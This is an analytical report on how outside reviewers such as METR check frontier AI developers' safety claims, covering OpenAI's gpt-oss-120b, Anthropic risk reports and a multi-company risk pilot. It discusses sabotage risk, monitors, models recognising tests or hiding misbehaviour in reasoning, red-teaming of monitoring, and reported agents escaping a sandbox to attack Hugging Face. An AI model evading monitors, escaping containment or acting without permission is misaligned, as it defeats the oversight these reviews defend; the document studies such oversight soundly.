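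OpenAI also refused to drop ProtocolQA from its assessment. The reviewer who proposed this thought the test covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI agreed that the test had limits but argued that removing it would leave a major gap. It also said that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release. The first argument is persuasive because o3 had already passed the other three tests. The second is weaker because OpenAI had set the scope itself.

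The last recommendation OpenAI declined was a method for estimating how much an open model could help an attacker with tasks that closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that its closed models had hardly ever refused the harmless stand-in tasks used in testing, so the comparison would reveal little. An outsider would need the earlier test results to judge this.

Eight of the eleven recommendations that were not acted on have no published reason. METR says OpenAI gave it a reason for each of METR's recommendations that the company did not adopt, but most of these reasons are private.

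### The request for clear thresholds

OpenAI lists the request for clear criteria as implemented, saying it had "clarified the preparedness criteria" and edited the paper. METR scores the same item as partly addressed. It had wanted to know, for example, which expert baselines a model would have to exceed to count as High.

OpenAI reports that on a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, every model beat the 80th-percentile expert's score of 63%, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. Whether the models passed therefore depends on which baseline is used, and a company that chooses the baseline after seeing the scores can pick the one that suits it.

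OpenAI told METR that it makes these decisions through "a holistic process" that also weighs threat models and safeguards. METR acknowledges that this is consistent with the published framework. When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" (set in advance) for biological and chemical capability. OpenAI did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them.

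METR would ideally like developers to publish thresholds and keep them unchanged from one model to the next. It concedes that this is difficult when new tests keep arriving. As a compromise, it suggests that developers show any updated threshold to the public or to external reviewers before running a test that uses it. This seems a modest request, since the company would still choose the threshold and would only be prevented from changing it afterwards.

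METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for review and approval. METR says the process did not change its conclusions, but it did make one material edit. OpenAI asked it to remove a comparison between the published paper and the earlier draft because drafts are confidential. METR had used the comparison to describe how OpenAI followed up on the request for criteria. Confidentiality is an ordinary reason for a cut, but this one removed evidence about the only high-urgency item still in dispute, and readers need that kind of comparison to judge follow-up.

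### How the count changes the rate

METR reports that OpenAI counted 9 of the 17 recommendations as adopted. METR's table adds up to 8, with 5 of 7 adopted on elicitation, 2 of 6 on additional tests, 0 of 1 on safeguards and 1 of 3 on other information. The disputed criteria item would account for the difference, though neither organisation says so.

An implementation rate is a weighted average:

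rate = sum of (w × s) ÷ sum of w

where w is the weight of a recommendation and s is its score, from 0 for no action to 1 for full implementation. The table applies this to METR's 17 recommendations. Where a row gives half credit, only the criteria item receives it, because METR identifies no other item as partly done.

| Method | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| METR's count, full implementation only | 8 ÷ 17 | 47% |
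| The same, but scoring the single plot as partial and giving it no credit | 7 ÷ 17 | 41% |
| METR's count, with half credit | 8.5 ÷ 17 | 50% |
| OpenAI's count, as METR reports it | 9 ÷ 17 | 53% |
| Elicitation and additional tests only | 7 ÷ 13 | 54% |
| High-urgency items weighted three times as heavily | (3 × 5 + 3) ÷ (3 × 6 + 11) | 62% |
| High-urgency items only | 5 ÷ 6 | 83% |
| High-urgency items only, with half credit | 5.5 ÷ 6 | 92% |
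| All other items | 3 ÷ 11 | 27% |

The 92% and 41% figures are both accurate, so a company could cite the first and a critic the second. The gap between 83% for high-urgency items and 27% for the rest is more informative than any single rate. OpenAI may have taken METR's priority levels into account. But four of the six high-urgency items were mainly requests to report or explain something, so they may also have been easier to finish. The published evidence isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

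OpenAI's totals for all three reviewers show a similar pattern, with 9 of 12 high-urgency recommendations done (75%) and 2 of the other 10 (20%). These totals are hard to reconcile with METR's figures, though. Subtracting METR's 17 recommendations from the total of 22 leaves 5 for SecureBio and Kang, but subtracting METR's 6 high-urgency recommendations from the total of 12 leaves 6 high-urgency ones. OpenAI may have merged overlapping recommendations or left out some of METR's requests for information. A numbered public list of the recommendations would have settled the question.

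The 14-day limit also raised the rate, because it excluded the work that developers are least likely to finish soon. Suppose, hypothetically, that the reviewers had made ten more recommendations that needed months of work, and OpenAI had completed one of them by the time METR counted. The rate would have fallen from 8 of 17 (47%) to 9 of 27 (33%), although the company had behaved no worse. The limit had a good purpose, since advice can't affect a release that has already happened. But a reviewer working under such a limit should list longer tasks separately, with their own deadlines, and leave them out of the rate for quick fixes.

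### The National Transportation Safety Board

The NTSB has followed up on its recommendations since 1967 without any power to enforce them. It tells recipients in *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* that it "can only make recommendations and advocate for their prompt enactment". It asks for a reply within 90 days, or 30 if the recommendation is urgent, and for an update at least once a year until the recommendation is closed. Recipients may propose another way to meet the same objective, and the NTSB decides whether the alternative is acceptable.

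Each recommendation has a named status. The main ones below come from the NTSB's *Status Explanation*.

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Open—Await Response | The NTSB has issued the recommendation and has no reply yet |
| Open—Acceptable Response | The recipient plans an action that would comply |
| Open—Unacceptable Response | The recipient disagrees or is too slow, and the NTSB still hopes to change its mind |
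| Closed—Acceptable Action | The recipient's response indicates that it has done what the NTSB asked |
| Closed—Acceptable Alternate Action | The recipient has met the objective in another way |
| Closed—Unacceptable Action | The recipient disagrees, and the NTSB sees no point in further argument |
| Closed—Reconsidered | The recipient has persuaded the NTSB that the recommendation was wrong or unnecessary |
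| Closed—No Longer Applicable | Events have removed the need for it |

The label "Reconsidered" is particularly useful in reviews of AI developers, because outsiders with a few weeks of access will sometimes be mistaken. When a developer successfully argues against a recommendation, the label avoids implying that the developer either carried it out or ignored it.

The NTSB defines acceptable closure by the recipient's response, so it often judges documents rather than practice. In April 2026 it closed three recommendations it had made to the aircraft manufacturer De Havilland Canada after a seaplane crash killed ten people in September 2022. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* explains that a part that locks the tail's trim mechanism had been missing. The manufacturer rewrote its maintenance manual so that mechanics replace this part whenever they take the mechanism apart, clarified the assembly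 instructions and warned operators about unapproved seals. Anyone can read the new manual, but that doesn't show whether every mechanic follows it.

The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* states that recipients have implemented 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations the agency has closed. The NTSB's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* applies the same 82% to all 15,682 recommendations issued. Both can't be right, because 1,143 recommendations were still open in September 2025. If the 82% applies only to closed recommendations, recipients have implemented between about 68% of all recommendations issued (if the NTSB has closed exactly 13,000) and about 76% (if it has closed every recommendation that was not open).

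The larger problem is that a rate based on closed recommendations leaves out those that recipients are still resisting. At the end of 2025, according to the NTSB, 197 recommendations to federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard had the status "Open—Unacceptable Response". The Federal Railroad Administration had 38 of them. That year the NTSB closed five recommendations to that agency as acceptable and none as unacceptable, so the agency's rate on closed recommendations was 100%. Carrier Management (2026) published a count by the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism of all 81 recommendations the NTSB sent to federal railroad regulators from 2015 to 2024. The Federal Railroad Administration had fully implemented five, or 6%. Some of the 81 were recent, and the NTSB says closure usually takes several years, but age can't explain most of the gap between the two rates.

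The NTSB issued 131 recommendations in 2025, or 302 if each is counted once per recipient. It counts closures per recipient, so its 113 acceptable closures that year should be compared with the 302. Its website, updated in August 2026, lists 67 acceptable closures for 2025, without an explanation for the difference.

Follow-up also takes staff. In 2025 the NTSB reviewed 132 responses, held 62 meetings with recipients, and followed up 138 times by email or phone. One response can cover several recommendations, but 132 is still few compared with the more than 1,100 open recommendations, each of which is supposed to get a yearly update. A small nonprofit reviewing several AI developers would have trouble keeping up sooner, so it should budget for follow-up when it agrees on the terms of the review.

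Because replies are public, outsiders can compare them with what officials say elsewhere. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB issued 50 recommendations. A Federal Aviation Administration spokesperson told The Air Current that the agency had fully addressed seven of the nearly three dozen directed to it. The outlet read the agency's letters on the NTSB's website and found them vague about how the agency would proceed on some recommendations. Six months after the final report, Homendy (2026) insisted in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy* that recipients must implement all 50.

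The 82% also doesn't show what happens after closure. A company can change its manual, close the item and then change the manual back. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents, tries to catch this. It periodically surveys recipients of major closed recommendations to see whether they still follow them, according to its *Recommendation Statuses*. AI developers replace their systems far more often than chemical plants do, so closed items about monitors and filters probably need rechecking with each major model.

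### Defects that close within a day

Some findings close much faster. OpenAI says it fixed the two vulnerabilities that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day.

UK AISI worked with OpenAI over a longer period, from May 2025 until after the release of GPT-5 in August, on safeguards against biological misuse. The teams met about once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by changing how it enforced its policies, and to others by further training the classifiers that detect misuse. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the vulnerabilities it fixed, so readers can't calculate the share.

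Developers fix defects like these quickly because both sides agree that they are defects, and repeating the attack shows whether the fix worked. A few engineers can often make the repair, and it doesn't limit the company's later decisions. Publishing a threshold for dangerous capability would, which may be why METR's request for one remained open while its requests for plots and definitions were resolved.

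The evidence for these repairs is uneven. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) checked OpenAI's changes by attacking the system again, and OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. By the end, developing an attack that got past the whole system required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI does not mention CAISI retesting the two vulnerabilities that OpenAI fixed in a day. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, credits CAISI's work with concrete security improvements but refers readers to the companies' own posts for the details, as does UK AISI.

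Quick repairs and slower recommendations should not be combined in one completion rate. A developer that fixed 20 small vulnerabilities and ignored 5 requests to change how it decides on releases would have a completion rate of 80%. It would be clearer to report the median number of days to a verified fix for the vulnerabilities and to list the five requests by name.

### A model follow-up record

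The NTSB's public files are a good starting point for recording follow-up. For each recommendation, a file on the 2023 train derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, lists a number, the full text, an overall status, a separate status for each recipient, a closing date and the letters exchanged (NTSB, 2025). A record for AI developers would also need to show the status the developer reports beside the one the reviewer assigns, the kind of check the reviewer made, and the test for closing the recommendation.

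The example below fills in one row of such a record, shown vertically, for METR's request for clear criteria. The closure test is a suggestion based on METR's proposed compromise. The entry "Open—Unacceptable Response" follows the NTSB's definition, because METR still asked OpenAI to reconsider after hearing its answer.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Review and item | METR's review of the gpt-oss-120b tests, sixth high-urgency item |
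| Finding | One biology test could decide whether a model counts as High, and the criteria are unclear |
| Recommendation | Give clear criteria for High capability, and justify them and the use of ProtocolQA |
| Priority level | High-urgency |
| Owner | None published; METR's advice went to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group |
| Deadline | None published; the scope implied 14 business days |
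| Developer's status | Implemented, according to OpenAI |
| Developer's reasons | The decision is holistic; ProtocolQA measures error detection that other tests miss; thresholds exist but are internal |
| Evidence supplied | Edits to the published paper; no thresholds |
| Reviewer's check | Read the published paper and raised the matter again; saw no thresholds |
| Reviewer's status | Partly addressed |
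| Equivalent NTSB status | Open—Unacceptable Response |
| Test for closure | An external reviewer sees the thresholds and the reasons for them before OpenAI runs the next tests that use them |
| Next check | None published; it should come before the next open-weight release |
| Redactions | One comparison between the draft and the published paper, removed at OpenAI's request |

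## Reviewing a developer's own risk report

The reviewer of a risk report reads the developer's written argument that its models pose little risk, asks for the evidence behind it, and publishes an opinion on whether the argument is sound. METR did this for Anthropic three times between October 2025 and May 2026. These reviews start after the developer has written its argument, whereas METR advised OpenAI on gpt-oss-120b while the company was still running its tests.

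The reviewer has to examine the evidence, the reasoning and whatever the developer left out. A developer might argue that its agents are safe to use inside the company because its monitor caught 95% of forbidden actions in a test. The reviewer can ask how many actions the developer tried, and whether 95% is good enough for agents that carry out thousands of tasks a day. Omissions are harder to spot. If the developer never connected the monitor to one group of machines, and the people who wrote the report didn't know, the reviewer won't find the gap by reading the report.

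### Right conclusion, weak support

A developer can be right that its models pose little risk and still publish a report that fails to show it. Someone deciding whether to use the current model mainly needs to know whether the conclusion is true. How well the report supports that conclusion matters more for the next model, because the developer will probably assess that model by the same method, and a method that gave the right answer by luck may not do so again.

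An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. A reviewer starts by putting the chance that a model is dangerous at 10%. The developer's evidence is a staff survey with a reassuring result. The reviewer thinks such a result would turn up 90% of the time with a safe model and 60% of the time with a dangerous one. The rule for updating is

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if dangerous ÷ chance of the evidence if safe)

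The odds of danger fall from 0.111 (1 to 9) to 0.074, so the probability falls only from 10% to about 7%. Then months of public use pass without any alarming reports, which the reviewer considers 20 times as likely with a safe model as with a dangerous one. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the probability drops to about 0.4%. The reviewer now agrees with the developer, but mostly because of evidence outside the report.

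In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR assesses each major claim in three ways and marks each separately. "Adequacy of information" means that the developer explains its evidence clearly and completely, and "analytical rigor" means that the reasoning supports the claim. The third mark records whether METR itself believes the claim, based on evidence from the report or elsewhere. METR can therefore agree with a claim even when it finds the developer's reasoning weak.

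### October 2025: the pilot

The first review covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that help to cause a later catastrophe, was very low but not negligible. It examined nine ways this could happen and supported its case with three general claims about the models' abilities and goals. No policy yet required this, and Anthropic described the exercise as practice, partly to try out internal and external review before it had to rely on them.

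METR saw the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal team at Anthropic, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to rule out a higher level of autonomy. It also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that its own judgement would depend on, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one.

In its first answers to the checklist, Anthropic said that training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning, which matters because monitors read that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though one interview is a limited check on so many assurances.

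METR agreed that the risk was low. Of the 16 claims it marked, it agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other 2. Its main recommendations were to:

- record incidents more thoroughly and share them with reviewers, so that a statement such as "we found nothing concerning" has more behind it;
- test the company's monitors against known incidents or against models deliberately trained to misbehave;
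- develop tests for models that can do tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours;
- predict each new model's performance in advance, so that surprises show up.

Anthropic's risk report and METR's review of it both changed during the review period, which ran from 20 August to 28 October. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 and 3. Some of the final 12 were new, so at least 12 of the original 23 were no longer listed. Anthropic (2025) confirms that it edited the report in response to the reviews. METR had also asked Anthropic to summarise some redacted material about how the models differed in capability. The published report says that Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the increase in computing used for Opus 4, though METR could not verify it.

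Most of these recommendations were for changes to the report. Those on incidents, monitors and predictions were for new work, and only later reports could show whether Anthropic had done it.

### March 2026: Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage report for every clearly more capable frontier model. Its next report covered Opus 4.6, the first model to require one under that commitment. Anthropic (2026) explains that it made the commitment because it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and the judgement had become more subjective than it liked.

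Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 again concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR received a version with five passages that the public did not see, along with a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) says it also used its own evidence, including a measurement of how long a task the model could complete and preliminary results from unreleased tests.

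METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought several supporting claims were weak without further analysis and experiments. It mainly doubted Anthropic's alignment assessment, which tests whether the model behaves as its developer intends. A model may behave differently if it recognises a test, and METR knew of some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. It recommended that Anthropic investigate more deeply how far models recognise tests and how far their written reasoning can hide misbehaviour. It acknowledged that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

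Anthropic sent METR a revised report on 3 March. METR published its reviews of both the 11 February version and the revision. It tells readers to prefer the first review because it covers the report as METR originally received it. Publishing both is good practice because readers can compare them to see which criticisms led to changes. OpenAI had such a comparison cut from METR's account of the gpt-oss-120b review.

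### May 2026: can the model automate research?

The third review covered one section of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. Anthropic judged that there was a very low risk that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in some field. The worry is that very fast progress in a field such as weapons, or in AI itself, could threaten international security before anyone could respond.

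As summarised in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the argument has roughly four steps:

1. Opus 4.6 can't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. It is therefore not close to fully automating AI research.
3. AI research serves as an early indicator for other fields, so the model is not close to automating those either.
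4. The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is therefore very low.

METR thought the third step was probably correct but wanted an argument for it, such as a comparison of how models and human experts perform in several fields. METR did not investigate the point deeply because it lacks expertise in areas such as biological weapons.

It objected more strongly to the move from the second step to the fourth. Ruling out full automation doesn't rule out a large increase in speed. AI research could still accelerate enormously if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction. Anthropic had reason to take this concern seriously, since the safety framework it adopted that same February already covered a doubling in the rate of AI progress.

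METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close to full automation and that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but it marked itself "uncertain" about whether the first claim was enough to establish the second.

### The staff survey

The whole argument depends on its first step, and the evidence for that step was mainly a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic relied on the survey because its models scored so high on most of its autonomy tests that the results no longer showed differences between them.

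The survey's central question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

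The table lists METR's criticisms and the severity it assigned to each. A "significant" problem creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but does not change METR's view of the conclusion.

| Problem | Severity | What METR recommended |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer covers everything from 0% to 50% | Significant | Offer an option such as "below 1%", or accept any percentage |
| People may be poor judges of how AI affects their own work | Significant | Report other evidence too, such as trends in algorithmic efficiency or spending on research |
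| The title and wording suggested that the aim was to rule the capability out | Minor | Use neutral wording |
| Only staff whose answers implied more risk got follow-up messages | Minor | No specific remedy |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor | Survey more people, and describe what access to the model they had and for how long |

The first problem is probably the worst. A 40% chance of automating an entry-level researcher's job within three months would be alarming. But if all 16 employees had privately given that estimate, each could have ticked the lowest box, and Anthropic would have reported the same result as if each had said 1%.

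METR doubted people's judgement because of its own randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity. It was especially sceptical that employees could estimate the best performance anyone might get from a model they had barely used.

The follow-up messages may deserve more than a minor rating. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges. Even gentle questions can skew a survey if they go only to people who gave one kind of answer. If Anthropic had also contacted five of the employees who answered "unlikely", some of them might have changed their answers in the other direction.

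Sample size matters less than these faults, but it still limits the result. If Anthropic had picked 16 employees at random and all 16 had sincerely rejected the claim, up to about 17% of all staff could still have accepted it (at 95% confidence). A larger survey would only measure staff opinion more precisely, which helps little if the staff are poor judges.

### Why METR agreed anyway

METR (2026) says that it would "likely disagree" with the conclusion based on the evidence in the original report alone. Anthropic had also privately shared an analysis of how its staff used Opus 4.6, results on an index of capabilities and examples of the model's mistakes. These lowered METR's estimate of the risk, but not enough for it to agree with the conclusion. Other evidence from outside the report persuaded it, mainly its own tests and the fact that people had used the model for months without any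 credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science.

This outside evidence is fairly good, because many researchers would have liked to automate their work, and some would surely have announced it if they had succeeded. But the evidence arrived only after the release, so it cannot show that Anthropic had good grounds for its conclusion in February. There will also be no public experience with a model that a company does not release, such as Model 2, which Anthropic disclosed in August.

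METR calls an issue "critical" only if it would make METR significantly disagree with the report's conclusion. It found no critical issues in May, but it says that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information and, if the answers fell short, rated some issues as critical. The lack of critical issues therefore partly reflects what happened after publication, though readers could take it as praise for the report. It would be clearer to rate the report on its own and, separately, its conclusion in light of everything known.

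### What changed after the May review

METR again wrote two versions of its review and sent both to Anthropic on 27 April. The original version assesses the report as it stood that day, and the updated version allows for the edits METR expected Anthropic to make. Two of the nine issues in the original do not appear in the updated version.

The significant issue was the survey count. One of the five employees Anthropic contacted had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted that person as a "no". METR expected the revised report to make this clear. The minor issue was that the report omitted the word "modest". The survey had asked about modest improvements to the software around the model, so the omission made the result sound slightly stronger than it was.

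Both are corrections to wording, and neither comes from METR's list of recommendations. All four significant criticisms of the reasoning and all three minor ones about the survey remain in the updated version. METR records no answer from Anthropic to its advice on redesigning the survey or reporting other indicators, so in the NTSB's terms those items would be "Open—Await Response".

Anthropic could not have redesigned a survey it had already run, so the natural time to act was the next risk report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic stated in the August report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. That statement at least addresses acceleration, which METR had found missing from the February argument. It is unclear whether METR's advice prompted it.

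### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic's safety framework now includes rules for these reviews. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of 8 July, says that the company will "work toward" regular public review of its risk reports and calls the practice an experiment. It makes a review compulsory only when two conditions hold together:

- Anthropic concludes that a model in the report has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. This means that the model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress has doubled in pace, plausibly in large part because of automation.
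- The public version omits so much that its readers could not meaningfully assess the conclusions. The chief executive, the responsible scaling officer (who oversees the policy), the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that this is the case.

The Trust is a governance body separate from the company's management. Since version 3.2 took effect on 29 April 2026, it has also been able to request a review of all or part of any risk report without waiting for either condition. Anthropic must then arrange the review, which may be public or private. Anthropic selects the reviewers, but the Trust must approve them, and neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the work may have a financial interest in the company.

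Under these conditions, Anthropic would not have had to commission any of METR's three reviews, because it did not consider the models capable enough. The second condition is also odd, because a company can only redact what it has written. If it never thought of a serious risk, its report could be published in full without requiring a review.

Reviewers see every section, with cuts only where the law requires them or where disclosure would endanger the company's legal rights. Version 3.4 lets Anthropic divide the sections among several reviewers. This makes sense for a report that covers both biology and AI research, but it could leave nobody outside the company responsible for judging how the parts fit together.

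The reviewers comment on the information, the reasoning, their disagreements with the report, ways to reduce risk, and whether the redactions are justified. In a full review, their findings become public. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. METR had less freedom in May because Anthropic could veto the whole review, though Anthropic did not veto it or redact anything.

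Anthropic's timetable is ambitious. It gives reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. METR's October review took 69 days, and in May a single section took it 52 days from the first private documents to the final text. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer will normally have approved the report before reviewers comment. Anthropic hopes to move the external review ahead of the board's and the Trust's reviews, and says it may require this later.

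The biggest gap in these terms is that the section on external review does not oblige Anthropic to answer the reviewers' recommendations. Under a separate clause, a third party will check about once a year whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, but this would not cover recommendations the policy never required it to answer. One added sentence could fix this by requiring each risk report to list the recommendations from the last review and what the company did about them.

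### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next full risk report on 14 August 2026, covering events up to 15 July. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) and The Next Web both report that the Trust could have asked for an external review but had not. Both accounts are second-hand, and Anthropic's July policy confirms only that the Trust had this power. The accounts also don't rule out a review that Anthropic arranged on its own initiative, or a later request from the Trust.

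If there was no review, Anthropic probably broke no rule. Its statement that research was not yet twice as fast suggests that it didn't consider the threshold crossed. But the report deserved a review, because Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and, according to The Next Web, senior people inside the company disagreed about whether to do so.

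Anthropic published a review of its draft risk report by one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. After 24 minutes, the model produced a review that called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected to the complete redaction of an informative incident. The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the report anyway. The exercise suggests that broad access can help a reviewer find omissions, but a company's own product cannot replace an external reviewer, a limitation the model acknowledged by declaring its conflict of interest.

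### Who chooses the questions

A written argument gives a reviewer specific claims to challenge. METR could accept that Opus 4.6 was far from full automation, reject the inference drawn from that, and identify the exact survey option that was too broad. The next reviewer can check whether Anthropic has fixed that step. A written verdict also makes it harder for a company to disregard its earlier claims. When Anthropic found a fault in its February assessment of biological and chemical weapons, it had to correct a published rating from "very low" to "low".

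That correction also shows the format's main weakness. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and converse with Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A later search found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. But The Next Web quotes the company as admitting that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

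METR had not reviewed the February sections on these weapons, but it might well have missed the gap even if it had. A reviewer could have checked every test of the filters and found the reasoning sound without checking the company's account of where the filters ran. The developer also decides which dangers to write about. thezvi finds it odd that the August report leaves cyberattacks out of its core threat models, in a year when AI agents had broken into real organisations. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes risk reports for the transparency they bring but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting".

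Reviewers can reduce this weakness by asking their own questions. The most revealing exchange in the October review started with a checklist that METR had written itself, and METR later went further by writing its own assessment of four companies. For a report about filters or monitors, the reviewer could first ask for a list of every system through which anyone can reach the models, and then check which safeguards run on each. An engineer with access to the logs, or an embedded evaluator, has a reasonable chance of noticing if the list leaves out a platform with 50,000 users.

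## How often to review and what each review covers

A warning about a threshold is most useful before the company starts using the model to build the next one. The outside review of Anthropic's August risk report came late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was published on 5 November, 113 days after the date it assesses. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In the meantime, Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

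### What starts a review

A fixed-calendar review starts on a date that the developer and the reviewer agree in advance, such as the first Monday in March. The company can't postpone it by delaying a launch, and the reviewer can plan staff for it. But the review can miss changes made between dates. If a developer switched off a monitor in April and restored it in January, a reviewer who arrived the following March would notice only by asking for the whole year's logs. A known date also gives the company time to put things in order before the reviewer arrives.

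A release-tied review starts when a developer prepares to launch a model. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June followed this pattern. The findings can arrive while the company can still add a safeguard or delay the launch, but the launch date limits the reviewer's time. The company also controls whether this kind of review happens, because it can keep a model unlaunched or give an existing model wider permissions without triggering one.

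An event-triggered review starts after something the parties have named, such as a security incident or an internal model passing a capability threshold. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* recounts how OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 26 August, METR published an investigation of the agents' behaviour. Reviewers can ask precise questions about a real failure, but somebody has to notice it first. Anthropic's misuse filters did not run on its contractor platforms for almost a year, and this gap would not have triggered a review while the company was unaware of it.

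### One model or the whole company

A review of one model gives a fairly precise result, such as the share of a set of tasks that a particular version completed, and another team can repeat the test. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, divides the danger from AI agents inside a company into means, motive and opportunity. Tests of a model cover only means and motive. Opportunity depends on the security of the company's systems, which a tester who sees only the model can't judge.

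A review of the whole company can cover all three, and several models at once, but it requires more access and staff time, and its verdict is usually vaguer. For example, "Monitoring was adequate in March" could be true of the company on average even if one team ran its agents without any monitor.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that, for risks from misaligned models, periodically assessing a company is much more promising than the current standard of assessing a single model at its public release. METR conducts such assessments and raises money for them, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The argument is still strong for models that stay inside the company.

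The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 in METR's November assessment, whose training finished in July, August to September, and September to October. A review tied to releases would not have covered any of them while Anthropic kept them internal. Staff using the most capable one told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. They had reported half that gain with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. People judge their own productivity poorly, as METR pointed out in its criticism of Anthropic's staff survey, but the answers suggest that unreleased models were doing a large amount of work.

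A model inside an AI company is close to things an attacker would want, including large amounts of computing power. Yet according to 80,000 Hours, the transparency laws in California, New York and the European Union apply to a model only once its developer starts selling it to the public.

Reviews of risk reports can have the same gap. METR's May review of Anthropic's argument about automated research, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. According to a footnote, neither the review nor Anthropic's own report applies to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, so the verdict did not cover all of Anthropic's models at the time.

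### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR tried a calendar-based review of whole companies in early 2026. The previous autumn, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) had set out a plan to periodically assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company "as an entity" and combine the results into public reports on the industry.

The pilot assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as they were between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress.

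According to its 2026 progress report, METR added its own evidence by using four of its own benchmarks and two from elsewhere, and by setting the models eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. It also drew on incidents that companies had reported privately. METR included findings from an exercise, proposed separately by an Anthropic employee, in which METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model and attacking the company's monitoring.

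METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR published a report on all four on 19 May. Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, says the public report is over 300 pages long. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small operations without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them very hard to find and shut down.

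The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, which METR describes as an improvement on earlier arrangements. METR nonetheless says that it did not design the pilot "to provide robust accountability", and it lists the following limits:

- Any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information.
- Companies could remove or anonymise such information, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
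- Companies saw a draft a week before publication. METR sent it as notice, not for approval, but made small edits in response to comments.
- METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, partly to protect its working relationships.
- It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the main assessment.
- It tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

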